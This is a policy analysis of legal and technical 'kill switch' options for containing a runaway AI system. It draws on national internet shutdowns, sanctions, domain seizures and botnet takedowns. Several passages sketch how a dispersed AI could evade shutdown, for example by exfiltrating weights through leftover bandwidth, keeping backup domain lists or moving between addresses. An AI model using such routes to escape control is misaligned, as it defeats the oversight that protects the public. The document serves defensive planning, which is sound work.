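A proposed clause for the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, set out in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would allow ministers to acquire "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. The powers are intended for cases where AI puts lives, essential services or national security at catastrophic risk, as Computer Weekly reported in *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. The bill already includes a power to give national security directions to regulated firms. In February 2026 an opposition MP tried to make explicit that these directions could require firms to disable hardware or software, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026). The House of Lords was still considering amendments in late August, as the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows.

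### A proposal for orders to infrastructure firms

Perez argues that lawmakers tend to imagine a single switch, whereas an AI agent can be running in several places at once. Perez identifies six places where someone might intervene:

1. the model itself
2. the interfaces through which the agent uses tools and services
3. the server that runs the agent's program
4. the servers that run the model
5. the chips underneath
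6. the power supply

Different companies usually control these. If the developer stops the model from answering, the agent's program may keep running, and instructions it has already issued may still take effect. If a cloud firm shuts down the program's server, someone can start the program elsewhere. None of the seven binding laws covers the servers, the chips or the power supply.

Perez therefore proposes that legislatures authorise an oversight agency to give emergency orders to cloud firms, model hosts and the gateways that connect agents to their tools. An order would have to identify the activity to be stopped, give reasons, limit disruption to other customers and state the conditions for resuming service. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. The companies involved would agree on a shutdown plan before deploying an agent. They would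 also need a way to authenticate orders, since an attacker who could forge one could switch off a hospital's software.

This would fix the main defect of section 706 and the Indian rules, which let officials close whole networks but do not help them stop one customer. The survey leaves out general telecommunications law, so governments have more power over infrastructure than it might suggest, though that power is usually crude. The proposal is also national, and it would help most in an incident involving several known companies that are mostly in one jurisdiction.

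New authority would also solve only part of the problem. For agentic systems in Perez's incident data, missing technology was a more common obstacle than missing authority.

### Egypt, 2011

Protests against Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, began on 25 January 2011. Just after midnight on 28 January, hours before a planned mass demonstration, the authorities ordered internet providers to disconnect. They also told mobile operators to suspend service in selected areas. Vodafone said Egyptian law obliged it to comply. Under a 2003 law, the state could take control of any operator's network on grounds of national security.

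The providers withdrew about 3,500 BGP routes within roughly 20 minutes. The monitoring company Renesys saw the large providers disappear one after another over several minutes, and thought this looked like the result of a series of phone calls.

Noor, a provider that served the stock exchange, stayed online until 31 January. The cables carrying traffic between Europe and Asia across Egypt also kept working, so the government isolated its own population without breaking a major international route. Some Egyptians used landlines to dial modems abroad. Google and Twitter set up phone numbers that turned voice messages into public posts.

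Service returned on 2 February, after five and a half days, and most routes reappeared within an hour. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimated the direct cost at $90 million, or about $18 million a day. This estimate excluded the effects on tourism and on companies that served customers abroad.

Mobile phones failed on what was probably the deadliest day of the uprising, when people needed them to call ambulances and find relatives. An official inquiry later counted at least 846 deaths during the whole uprising, but it is impossible to say how many of them working phones would have prevented. The shutdown didn't keep Mubarak in power, and he resigned on 11 February. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour has argued that losing the internet and phones drew more people into the streets and spread the protests across Cairo.

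### Iran, 2026

Iran had built its network with state control in mind. Nearly all its international traffic passes through gateways run by a state telecom company and a state research institute. The authorities still needed about a day to disconnect most of the country in November 2019, but they did it in an evening on 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests.

Cloudflare's measurements show that most of the country's IPv6 routes disappeared in the afternoon. Traffic fell by almost 90% between 8:00 and 8:30 p.m. local time and had practically stopped by 10:15 p.m. The monitoring group NetBlocks put connectivity at about 1% of normal.

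Unlike Egypt, Iran left most of its IPv4 routes in place and blocked traffic at the gateways, which allowed officials to readmit chosen users. Several universities regained access for a few hours the next day, and some state bodies kept theirs. Phone service also failed widely, and many people could not call abroad until 13 January. People still sent videos out of the country through smuggled Starlink dishes, although jamming made the connections unreliable.

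The authorities began to restore access in late January, then imposed another near-total shutdown on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The February shutdown lasted for weeks. Iran's communications minister put the cost of the January shutdown at about $36 million a day, twice the Egyptian estimate.

Security forces killed thousands of protesters in January, most of them in the first two days of the shutdown. The government reported 3,117 deaths, while the activist news agency HRANA had confirmed about 7,000 by mid-February. The shutdown made it harder for people to warn one another, find the missing and tell the outside world, though it didn't cause the killings. Any government that asks for shutdown powers against AI will have to overcome the suspicion that it, or a later government, would use them this way.

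Even Iran's shutdown would have left gaps that an AI system could use. Suppose a country normally exchanges 5 trillion bits a second with the rest of the world, and a shutdown leaves 1% of that. If the AI system could use all of the remaining 50 billion bits a second, it could transfer a model with a trillion one-byte weights in 160 seconds. In practice, it would have to break into an organisation that still had access, and could use only part of that organisation's capacity.

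### Why it works at home and not abroad

A state can revoke the licences that carriers need, and its police can enter their buildings and arrest their staff. If only a few companies connect a country to the outside world, the government can give orders to all of them in an evening. In 2012 Renesys counted 61 countries and territories where only one or two companies had direct connections to foreign providers, and another 72 with fewer than ten. In 32, including the United States and the Netherlands, more than 40 companies had such connections. Cutting off one of these countries would need many more orders, and just a few refusals or oversights would leave usable routes.

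A shutdown is also best at blocking traffic that crosses the border. Machines inside the country can often still communicate with one another, and Iran has spent years building a domestic network for that purpose. An AI system already running in several Iranian data centres could have kept operating and perhaps spreading between them. To stop it, the government would have had to go to those data centres, and an order to their owners would have been more effective and less harmful than a national blackout.

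The same licences give a government no power over carriers in another country. Article 35 allows it to refuse to exchange traffic with that country, but the copies there will keep running and can reach the rest of the world by other routes. Stopping them with shutdowns would require every government with copies on its territory to act. If 20 countries had copies and each government independently had a 90% chance of acting in time, the chance of all 20 doing so would be about 12%.

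## When states tried to cut off other states

A government that cannot send police into a foreign carrier's offices can turn to the organisations that supply the carrier with domain names, IP addresses, connections or software. Ukraine asked two such organisations to act against Russia in 2022, and both refused. The United States and the European Union have had more success with court orders and sanctions, though mostly against individual websites, companies and people.

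### Ukraine's request

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote to ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby. He asked ICANN to revoke the Russian domain endings .ru and .рф and the old Soviet ending .su, to help revoke the certificates of websites that used them, and to shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg (Fedorov, 2022). He said he would also ask RIPE NCC, the regional address registry, to withdraw the right of all its Russian members to use their IP addresses. He wanted to stop Russian propaganda, so that people would look for reliable information under other domain endings.

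Marby refused Ukraine's request on 2 March, writing that ICANN stays neutral and has "no sanction-levying authority". Its policies let it act on a country's domain ending, such as .ru, when authorised people in that country ask, but not when another country does. He warned that acting alone would have "devastating and permanent effects" on trust in the system, according to the passages quoted in Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*. Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off from the domain* reports that he also said people need broad internet access to get reliable information.

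ICANN chose its policy of neutrality, and American law could override it, but the US government, which has the most power over the root, did not try. On 10 March a group of organisations warned President Biden that cutting off Russians would hurt those organising against the war (Access Now, *Civil society letter to Biden Admin re Russia sanctions and internet access*, 2022). By April the government had decided that it wanted Russians online, and the Treasury issued a general licence that let most internet communication services continue in Russia despite the sanctions.

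Marby's claim that ICANN lacked authority was stronger for some requests than for others. ICANN does not issue website certificates, so it had none to revoke. It also had no procedure for removing .ru at Ukraine's request, but ICANN and Verisign could have edited the root zone file if they had been willing to break their own rules.

Marby replied that independent operators maintain the root server system. Yet the address in Fedorov's letter, 199.7.83.42, belongs to the root server that ICANN runs. The engineer David Conrad pointed out on a network operators' mailing list that ICANN could conceivably shut down its own machines in Russia, though other operators had many more there. Daniel (2022) replied that anyone can copy the root zone and set up a local server, so closing these machines "will not solve anything".

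The best reason for refusing was the harm to civilians. *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions* (Woodcock and others, 2022) explains in a technical annex that almost everyone who depends on the Russian domain endings is a Russian-speaking civilian, while military networks are unlikely to rely on DNS servers outside their control. Revoking a Russian bank's certificate would expose its customers to fraud until the bank got a new one, and nobody can reverse a revocation. The Russian state could have a certificate authority under its influence issue a replacement.

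On 10 March, RIPE NCC's managing director, Hans Petter Holen, refused to withdraw the addresses. He wrote that RIPE NCC had no mandate to do so and had to follow Dutch law and the policies its community had agreed (RIPE NCC, 2022). Withdrawing the addresses would probably have no immediate effect on Russian traffic, and it would make it harder for network operators to see where traffic came from and decide what to block. In an AI emergency, defenders would need the same address records to trace an attacking machine.

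The lock that Dutch police ordered in 2011 had shown that Holen was right about the membership database. If a registry withdrew addresses and reassigned them, the old holder could keep announcing them, and the two networks would compete for them.

Woodcock and the other signatories thought manipulating RPKI's signed routing records could be precise, fast, easy to reverse and reasonably effective against a target such as a Russian military network. They still called the risk unacceptable because networks might respond by leaving RPKI, which would weaken everyone's security and make the measure less effective next time.

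RIPE NCC obeys European sanctions on named organisations by freezing their registrations. The organisations then cannot acquire or transfer addresses, but their networks keep running. In *Weaponization of stolen IP addresses*, Ukraine's state news agency, Ukrinform, has since accused RIPE NCC of serving occupation authorities in breach of those sanctions.

Some Ukrainians were bitter about the refusals. Oksana Prykhodko wrote from Kyiv that Ukrainians had received Starlink terminals from Elon Musk but no real support from ICANN or RIPE NCC. Teelucksingh (2022) answered her message with a link to ICANN's reply. RIPE NCC did promise that Ukrainian members would not lose their addresses if the war kept them from paying their bills.

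### The companies that left Russia

Two large American carriers went further than ICANN or RIPE NCC without a government order. Cogent told its Russian customers that it would end service on 4 March 2022, citing sanctions and the uncertain security situation. Its chief executive said the company did not want to keep ordinary Russians offline but feared that the Russian state would use its network for attacks. Lumen, which Kentik had ranked as the leading international carrier for Russian traffic, announced on 8 March that it was leaving too because of growing security risks inside Russia.

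Russia stayed connected because its big providers, such as Rostelecom, also bought service from other foreign carriers and connected to foreign networks at exchange points outside the country. If a provider has five equal links abroad, uses half of their total capacity, and loses two of them, the remaining three run at 83% of capacity. Its customers may notice slower connections at busy times, but they do not lose access. The London Internet Exchange stopped serving Rostelecom and the mobile operator MegaFon in mid-March, but this did not isolate them either.

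The Russian government's own actions were easier for ordinary users to notice. In the same weeks it blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter.

Namecheap, an American domain registrar, told its Russian customers to move to another company. DigiCert, a large certificate authority, paused new certificates for Russian customers. But Let's Encrypt continued to serve most Russian websites, and Cloudflare said it would stay in Russia because Russians needed more internet access, not less.

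Mattijs Jonker, Gautam Akiwate and colleagues tracked Russian websites through the spring of 2022 and found that most had already been hosted in Russia before the invasion. Let's Encrypt, an American non-profit that already issued most new certificates for Russian sites, came to issue nearly all of them as its competitors left. Withdrawals by several suppliers took few sites offline, but they left Russian websites more dependent on Let's Encrypt. Russia also set up a state certificate authority that March, but the major Western browsers did not accept it.

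These withdrawals would hardly have slowed an AI system running in a Russian data centre. The companies gave public notice and withdrew over about two weeks, and their customers were free to find other suppliers. An emergency measure would require the carriers to act quickly and together against one network.

### A blocklist run by operators

*Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions* mainly proposed a way to impose internet sanctions. Bill Woodcock, who runs the internet infrastructure organisation Packet Clearing House, published it on 10 March 2022 with dozens of co-signatories, including members of the European Parliament, ICANN's founding president and engineers from several network companies. The signatories opposed disconnecting a whole population, but accepted that military and propaganda agencies could be legitimate targets.

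The signatories wanted a small group, drawn from across the internet community, to examine violations of international norms and decide by consensus whom to sanction. The group would publish the targets' IP addresses and domain names as data feeds. Subscribing networks would load the addresses into their routers, which would reject the targets' routes or discard their traffic. They would load the domain names into their resolvers, which would stop looking them up. Large operators already use such feeds against spam and malicious software, so they would need no new technology. Any network could unsubscribe at any time, so the group could not force anyone to block anything.

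On the operators' mailing list, Mel Beckman called it "a colossal mistake to weaponize the Internet" and warned of unintended consequences. Woodcock (2022) replied in *The role of Internet governance in sanctions* that the signatories shared this worry and therefore opposed unplugging countries. Knodel (2022) objected in *Censorship* that the signatories had ignored effects on other political negotiations, and cited the dispute as evidence that there was no consensus. A group of European network engineers had published a rival appeal, *Keep the Internet Open* (2022), the day before.

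The big carriers never adopted such a list as a common response to the war. The objectors had a point about precedent, because a group that blocks one government's broadcasters will soon be asked to block others. But the design is sensible. Much of the argument was about who deserves punishment, and operators would not need to settle that before blocking an AI system that was attacking hospitals. They would still need to agree that the evidence was good. If that took days, the AI system could move to other addresses in the meantime, and the list might mostly block new users of the old addresses, as happened with Piracy Shield.

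### American control over .com

The United States seized the domain names of 36 websites on 22 June 2021, without needing anyone's consensus. Thirty-three belonged to the Iranian Islamic Radio and Television Union, which the Treasury had sanctioned eight months earlier, and three to Kataib Hezbollah, an Iraqi militia that Iran supports. American companies administered the names, and the owners had no licence to buy services from them, according to The Iran Primer's *U.S. Seizes Websites Tied to Iran*. The government obtained court orders, and visitors to the sites then saw a seizure notice.

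Several of the names ended in .tv, the country code of Tuvalu, a Pacific island state. The United States could still reach them because Verisign, an American company, ran the .tv registry at the time.

The seizures worked immediately, but their effect did not last. Press TV, Iran's English-language broadcaster, lost presstv.com and told its audience to use presstv.ir, which was registered in Iran and worked worldwide. The Iran Primer lists four earlier rounds of seizures since January 2020, which brings the total to 160 domain names in about 18 months. Names containing "almasirah", as in the Yemeni channel Al Masirah, appear in both the October 2020 and June 2021 rounds.

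The 2021 round may also have included a mistake. The director of Shia Rights Watch suspected that officials had confused Al Anwar TV, whose owner criticizes Iran, with a pro-Iranian rival called Al Anwar 2. The Committee to Protect Journalists (2021) complained that the Justice Department had not published a list of the sites and asked it to explain its reasons. If officials who had months to prepare could confuse two television stations, they could also misidentify a server during an AI emergency.

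A broadcaster needs a publicly known domain name and has to tell its audience when the name changes, but copies of an AI system could agree on a long list of backup names in advance. Seizing one name would then interrupt them only until they tried the next, unless officials had found the list and seized every name on it at once.

### Why a court would not hand over .ir

The plaintiffs in *Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (Henderson, 2016) were American victims of terrorist attacks and their relatives, who had won judgments worth hundreds of millions of dollars against Iran, Syria and North Korea. In June 2014 they served papers on ICANN to try to seize those countries' IP addresses and country-code domains, such as Iran's .ir. They hoped to earn money by selling or licensing the right to run the domains.

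A lower court ruled that country-code endings such as .ir were not property that creditors could seize under local law. On 2 August 2016, the appeals court in Washington also ruled for ICANN, but for a different reason. It assumed, without deciding, that the endings were property and that the governments had some stake in them. But the statute the plaintiffs relied on lets a court protect people not responsible for the original wrong, and the judges saw no way to hand over .ir without harming such people. They did not rule on the IP addresses because the plaintiffs had not properly argued that part of their claim.

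Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson explained the technical problem in her opinion. The list of individual .ir names is on a server in Iran, and an American court cannot make the server's manager hand over the list. If ICANN pointed .ir at the plaintiffs' new server, that server would not have the existing names, and people outside Iran would lose access to them. Seizing a .com name avoids this problem because the list of .com names is in Virginia.

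Iran could also order its internet providers to keep using the old server. The same name might then lead to one website in Iran and a different one elsewhere. If other countries followed Iran's version, the world could end up with competing root zones. The plaintiffs had conceded that ICANN has its role only because "the global community allows it to play that role". The American government supported ICANN and warned that a seizure might turn that community against it permanently. The court found this possibility realistic enough to justify protecting ICANN.

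*Weinstein* does not prevent the US government from ordering a change to the root in an emergency. The plaintiffs were private creditors, and the court used discretion that one statute gave it. A president who invoked emergency powers would raise different legal questions. But the harm the judges described comes from how the DNS works, so it would be the same whoever gave the order.

### Cloud accounts and sanctions

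On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. That May, court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (AP report, as circulated by De Martin, 2025).

Microsoft (2025) gave a different version of events on 28 May. It said it had been in contact with the ICC throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and had never stopped serving the court. This wording does not make clear who turned off the official's account.

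Microsoft's Hugh Milward was more definite before British MPs in February 2026, saying that the ICC had made the decision, not Microsoft (Business and Trade Committee, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026). The MPs were unconvinced. Charlie Maynard argued that the US government has "a much bigger stick" over Microsoft than anyone else, and Martin Wrigley doubted that Khan would have given up the account without the sanctions. Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record, according to *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, Briefly's digest of a report in The Register. The company returned to its statement that it had been in contact throughout, the digest says.

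Either the International Criminal Court's administrators or Microsoft could have disabled one account, and it may not matter much which did. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* explains that people who serve a sanctioned person risk up to 20 years in prison or a $1 million fine. With penalties like these, Washington does not have to name an account or order Microsoft to disable it.

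The measure cut off one person and left the institution running, but it worried the rest of the court. Staff backed up evidence in case Microsoft had to stop serving the court, and in October 2025 the ICC confirmed that it was moving to German open-source office software. The legal scholar Benjamin Thorne said the sanctions had complicated investigations without stopping them. Thorne expected sanctions on the whole court, which Trump was reportedly considering, to halt its work.

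European sanctions had a similar effect on an Indian company. On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Within ten days Microsoft had suspended its services to Nayara, whose staff lost their email and Microsoft Teams, and Nayara sued in Delhi. Nayara complained that Microsoft was withholding "its own data, proprietary tools, and products" even though Nayara had paid for its licences (The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025). Microsoft declined to comment (Profit, *Russia-backed Indian refiner sues Microsoft over suspended services*, 2025).

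Nayara argued that the suspension had no basis in Indian law or in its contract. Thyagarajan wrote in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that Microsoft had reportedly acted to comply with the European sanctions. Neither company is European, but Microsoft does a great deal of business in Europe, which gives the EU jurisdiction over it.

Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, just before a hearing. Nayara withdrew its case, so the court never decided whether the suspension was lawful. During the suspension, Nayara had switched to Rediff, an Indian email provider, but could not recover the messages and files it had stored with Microsoft, according to Outlook Business.

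Microsoft has also cut off a customer without a government order. In September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services to one unit of Israel's defence ministry. The announcement followed the company's own review and came about seven weeks after The Guardian published allegations about the unit.

In April 2025, however, Smith pledged that Microsoft would go to court if a government ordered it to halt its European data centres. If it seemed to be losing, it would store code in Switzerland where European partners could get it, Fortune reported. European customers want this protection against political pressure from Washington. The pledge could also obstruct an American order to shut down an AI system in those data centres, at least until Microsoft and European governments were satisfied that the emergency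 was real.

### Who complied, and how an AI emergency might differ

| Point of control | Target | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root zone | Russia's endings | ICANN refused | 2 days after Ukraine's letter |
| Address registry | All Russian members | RIPE NCC refused | 10 days after Ukraine announced its request |
| Carriers | Russian customers | Cogent and Lumen left | 8 and 12 days after the invasion |
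| Registries run by American companies | 36 websites | US authorities seized the names | 8 months after sanctions on most of the owners |
| Cloud services | Nayara Energy | Microsoft suspended, then restored, its services | Suspended within 10 days of the sanctions, restored after 12 |
| Cloud services | ICC prosecutor | Account disconnected | Within 14 weeks of the sanctions |

The technical steps take minutes or hours, so lawyers and managers account for most of these delays. The organisations that keep shared lists refused to act against a whole country. Companies were more willing to drop their own customers, especially when they faced legal penalties for keeping them. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and the requests differed in more than their technical target. For example, Ukraine had no jurisdiction over ICANN, whereas the United States had jurisdiction over Verisign and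 Microsoft.

An AI emergency would weaken the argument from neutrality. ICANN and RIPE NCC did not want to take sides between two states, but a runaway program isn't a state, and Russia and Ukraine might both want it stopped. The argument would apply again if most of the affected machines were in one country and its rivals were asking for a cut-off. Officials at the registries would then have to judge within hours whether the danger was real or a pretext, and they have no staff or procedure for that.

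The authority would still be lacking unless someone wrote new rules beforehand. A country can already ask for changes to its own domain ending. A government that wanted to stop an AI system on its own territory could do this, but it could act faster by going to its own registry, carriers and data centres.

The harm to civilians would be just as great, and the benefit would probably be smaller, because an AI system that had stored numerical addresses would not need .ru. ICANN would be right to refuse such a request even if everyone agreed about the danger.

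Cloud companies would probably be the most willing to help, since they would have their own machines to protect. They know how to suspend a customer, but in the sanctions cases a government had already named the customer. If an agent took over a real business's account, Microsoft might stop the agent by suspending the account, as it did with Nayara's, but this would also lock the business out of the records of what the agent had done.

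## How worms and botnets were contained

Worms and botnets are the closest precedents for a dispersed AI incident. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help. A botnet is a group of infected computers whose operator can give orders to all of them at once. Gruetzemacher's distinction between containment and neutralisation applies to nearly all of these cases. Defenders could often cut infected machines off from the people controlling them within days or weeks, but many of the machines stayed infected for years.

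### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, when the internet had about 60,000 computers, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a worm that infected thousands of them. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, explains that it exploited flaws in common Unix programs, guessed passwords, and used machines that accepted logins from one another without a password. Infected machines slowed down or stopped as copies piled up on them. Morris had tried to limit this, but the worm still copied itself onto an already infected machine one time in seven, which was far too often, according to eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*

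Nobody had authority over the whole network, so each site chose its own response. Some organisations, including the US Department of Defense, unplugged their connections to avoid infection. In under 12 hours, programmers at Berkeley had worked out interim steps to halt the worm, and by about 9 pm the next day they had fixes for all the flaws. They sent these out over the internet, but the sites that had disconnected were hard to reach.

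Fixes for the Morris worm had to travel over the same network as the worm. Eric Allman, who wrote one of the programs the worm exploited, said that disconnecting "also broke down our major communications channel" and slowed the recovery, according to Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20*. A friend of Morris had posted an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping the worm, but a gateway outage blocked the message. Disconnecting may still have been sensible for sites not yet infected.

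### McColo

McColo was a hosting company in California whose customers included the controllers of several botnets. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* complains that anti-spam groups had warned about it for years without effect. Then the Washington Post showed the results of an investigation to McColo's two carriers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, and on 11 November 2008 both cut it off. No court or government ordered them to. Six major botnets lost contact with their controllers, according to Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*

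Estimates of the resulting fall in spam ranged from 5% to 90%, partly because some companies counted only the messages that got past their first filters, which already stopped most botnet spam. Spamhaus counted all attempts and saw a fall of about 60%, while Google (2009) measured 70%.

The infected computers could still receive commands. Four days later McColo briefly reconnected through a reseller of the carrier Telia, and the computers started sending spam again until Telia cut the connection a few hours later. Some of the controllers moved to Russia. In January Google reported that spam had risen 156% since November. If Google measured from the low point, which was 30% of the old level, spam was already back to about 77% of that level (0.30 × 2.56). Google found that spam had fully recovered by the second half of March.

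Spamhaus also assumed that the shutdown had disrupted any police investigations into McColo's customers. A carrier that cut off a host running an AI system could similarly disrupt an investigation if investigators had not yet saved the records they needed to find other copies of the system.

If machines in Srizbi, one of the six botnets, lost their controllers, they would look for new ones under domain names that the botnet's authors could register. The security company FireEye registered the names first and kept the authors out for about two weeks, but it couldn't afford to continue, and the authors regained control.

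### Conficker

If infected machines always contact the same few domain names, defenders can block those names. Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared on 21 November 2008, avoided this by calculating a new list of names every day. Its author could do the same calculation in advance, register one name on the list and wait for the machines to contact it.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, recounts the response to the Conficker worm through interviews with 15 of the people who fought it. Early versions of the worm generated 250 domain names a day under five top-level domains, later eight. Researchers learned to predict the names by taking the program apart, and some began registering them one by one at their own expense.

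In early February 2009, about ten weeks after the worm appeared, Microsoft, ICANN, several registries and independent researchers agreed to register or block all the worm's domain names. ICANN waived its fees, which it had never done for such a reason. The job was manageable because only three companies ran the five original domain endings. When Microsoft announced the group on 12 February, its members had already registered or blocked every name for the next ten days.

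Four days later, the author released a version that could receive updates without looking up a domain name. Another version soon followed. From 1 April, it would generate 50,000 domain names a day under more than 100 endings, mostly country codes. Machines infected with it could also pass updates directly to one another.

The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries around the world to help. ICANN had never tried to contact all the country registries in an emergency, so it used whatever contacts it could find. Most registries agreed. A few said their law did not allow it, and some wanted a court order before blocking a name that already had an owner. One accused ICANN of threatening it. China agreed quickly and, according to some analysts, took over names that were already in use without checking who owned them.

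This effort received much more cooperation than Ukraine did in 2022, when it asked ICANN to remove Russia's domain endings. Nobody had to take sides between two states, and most of the names on the list did not belong to anyone. When the group shut down a legitimate website, it promptly restored the site.

The worm's author needed to register only one domain name to reach infected machines, so the defenders had to block every name on the day's list. With the early versions, the author could use a single missed name out of 250 to reach every machine that worked through the list. Each machine with the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so the author could use one missed name to reach only about 1% of them in a day. But if the defenders blocked 99.8% of the list and missed 100 names, each machine would have about a 63% chance of trying at least one of the missed names (1 − 0.998^500).

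On 10 and 17 March the group failed to register two domain names, and more machines upgraded to the new version, nearly a million in all. In April the author used the direct links between machines to install a spam program and fake antivirus software on some of them. Still, the group kept the author from controlling most of the botnet, and nobody used Conficker for the attacks on critical infrastructure that some researchers feared. The group can't take all the credit, because the author may have lost interest or been frightened off by the publicity.

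The defenders were much less successful at removing the worm. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw a month before the worm appeared, but a year later between five and thirteen million computers were still infected with an early version. The defenders could not simply tell these machines to delete the worm, because its author had used encryption to block commands from anyone else.

All the group's members were volunteers, and many worked nights and weekends alongside other jobs. Police agencies from several countries followed the mailing lists but were unable or unwilling to contribute formally. ICANN's *Conficker Summary Review* (2010) covers nearly a year of containment, after which the group still had to continue because infected machines were looking up domain names every day.

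### WannaCry

The WannaCry worm, which depended on a single domain name, began encrypting files and demanding a ransom on 12 May 2017. It reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries and seriously disrupted England's National Health Service (NHS), according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017).

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who writes as MalwareTech, described how he stopped the WannaCry worm in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). He got a copy of the worm on the afternoon of the outbreak, saw that it tried to contact an unregistered domain name, and registered the name. He did not have or need any special authority to do this. He registered such names as part of his job, to count infected machines, and had registered several thousand in the previous year.

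When Hutchins registered the domain, he did not know that the worm would shut itself down if it could reach it. That evening, an employee told him that the registration had caused the worm to encrypt everyone's files. He tested this by running the worm twice. Nothing happened when the worm could reach the domain, but it encrypted his test machine when he blocked the domain. He suspected that the worm's developers had meant the check to detect researchers' test systems, some of which answer every lookup, even for domains that do not exist.

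A hasty network order could therefore have made things worse. If a hospital cut its internet connection but left its computers linked to one another, the worm could no longer reach the domain name and would keep running. Blocking the domain name at a carrier because infected machines were contacting it would have had the same effect. Hutchins thanked Britain's National Cyber Security Centre for helping ensure that nobody mistook his servers for the criminals'.

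He warned that the name stopped only this version and the attackers could remove the check and try again. Vulnerable computers still needed the patch, and machines the worm had already encrypted stayed that way.

The NHS also repeated a problem from 1988. Many local organisations could not email the national bodies because their systems were infected or shut down, and the NHS had never rehearsed for a national cyberattack (Digital Health News, *NHS could have fended off Wannacry disruption says NAO report*, 2017).

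### DNSChanger

The DNSChanger malware changed the settings on victims' computers and home routers so that they depended on servers run by a criminal gang to look up domain names. The gang made money by sending people to advertisements. According to *U.S. v. Tsastsin et al. Indictment* (Bharara, 2011), the malware infected more than four million computers in 100 countries and earned the gang at least $14 million. Estonian police arrested six of the seven suspects on 8 November 2011.

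The FBI wanted the servers as evidence, but if it had unplugged them, the victims would have lost access to most of the internet. A US court allowed the non-profit Internet Systems Consortium to run replacements. Its chairman, Paul Vixie, moved the victims to the new servers overnight in New York. In CircleID's *DNS Changer*, he put the number of victims at about half a million. Bharara's much larger figure may count everyone infected since the scheme began.

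The court order was due to expire on 9 March 2012, but the judge extended it by four months because hundreds of thousands of victims still relied on the replacement servers. Many people ignored the warnings because their internet still worked, and some had to reinstall Windows or repair their router settings. Some internet providers began running their own replacement servers. Vixie opposed this if it meant never fixing the machines, and wrote that society was "much better at strategies for coping" than at repair.

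The gang's IP addresses were also a risk, because whoever received them next could take over the victims' lookups. The authorities therefore wanted the registries to lock the records, according to Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge. The American judge explicitly applied the order to every regional registry in the world, according to the Internet Governance Project. ARIN obeyed. Dutch police ordered RIPE NCC to lock its records, but that lock lasted only two months.

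RIPE NCC also sued the Dutch state. It argued that the law the police had used lets them require people to tolerate an interference but not to take action. The prosecutor had reserved the right to seize the "RIPE NCC administration" without saying what that meant, and RIPE NCC saw this as a permanent threat. It argued that Dutch law does not allow the seizure of data, and that taking its servers would disrupt networks unrelated to the case.

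The court dismissed the claim on procedural grounds without considering these arguments. Pawlik (2013) told members in *Handling Requests for Information, Orders and Investigations from Law Enforcement* that RIPE NCC would not appeal and would carry out only legally binding orders in future. If responding to an AI emergency required freezing address records in the Netherlands, a police request might therefore not be enough.

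RIPE NCC began reassigning the Operation Ghost Click IP addresses in the summer of 2012, when 200,000 to 300,000 computers were still infected. A volunteer in the clean-up warned in Dark Reading's *Some 'Operation Ghost Click' IP Addresses Back From The Dead* that criminals who obtained the addresses could regain control of all those computers.

### Takedowns in 2026

Police and companies now cooperate against botnets much more routinely, but they still face some that no single server controls. One was Sality, a 23-year-old botnet whose infected machines communicated directly with one another. On 31 August 2026, American authorities led an operation against it with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. At the botnet's peak, its operator had access to up to a million machines, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026).

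The investigators used a sinkhole, a server that receives the traffic infected machines would otherwise send to the criminals. Kitson (2026) reports in *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet* that investigators also seized Sality's domain names in the United States, and that the security company CrowdStrike helped cut off the infected computers. The botnet could be stopped even though its machines were linked directly to each other, but the operation took years to prepare.

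In March 2026 American and foreign authorities moved against four botnets, including Aisuru and KimWolf, which together had hijacked more than three million devices. Their operators rented the devices out for attacks that flood a target with traffic. Aisuru alone had issued more than 200,000 attack commands, according to the US Department of Justice's *Authorities Disrupt World's Largest IoT DDoS Botnets* (2026). KimWolf could infect devices that a home network would normally shield from the internet. In January a security company had published the flaw KimWolf used, but this slowed its spread only somewhat, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

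Authorities sometimes remove malicious software themselves. In November 2026 the US government said it had deleted Gootloader from more than 100 servers. Criminals had used the malware in ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims. The government also seized related domain names, according to *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026).

Authorities can remove malware on a larger scale if they capture a botnet's command system. In August 2023 the FBI captured the command system of Qakbot, a botnet that had infected more than 700,000 computers, and used it to send infected machines a program that uninstalled the malware. Nobody had arrested the operators, and a new version was circulating by December.

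### Containing and removing

| Case | Point used | Who decided | What it stopped | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
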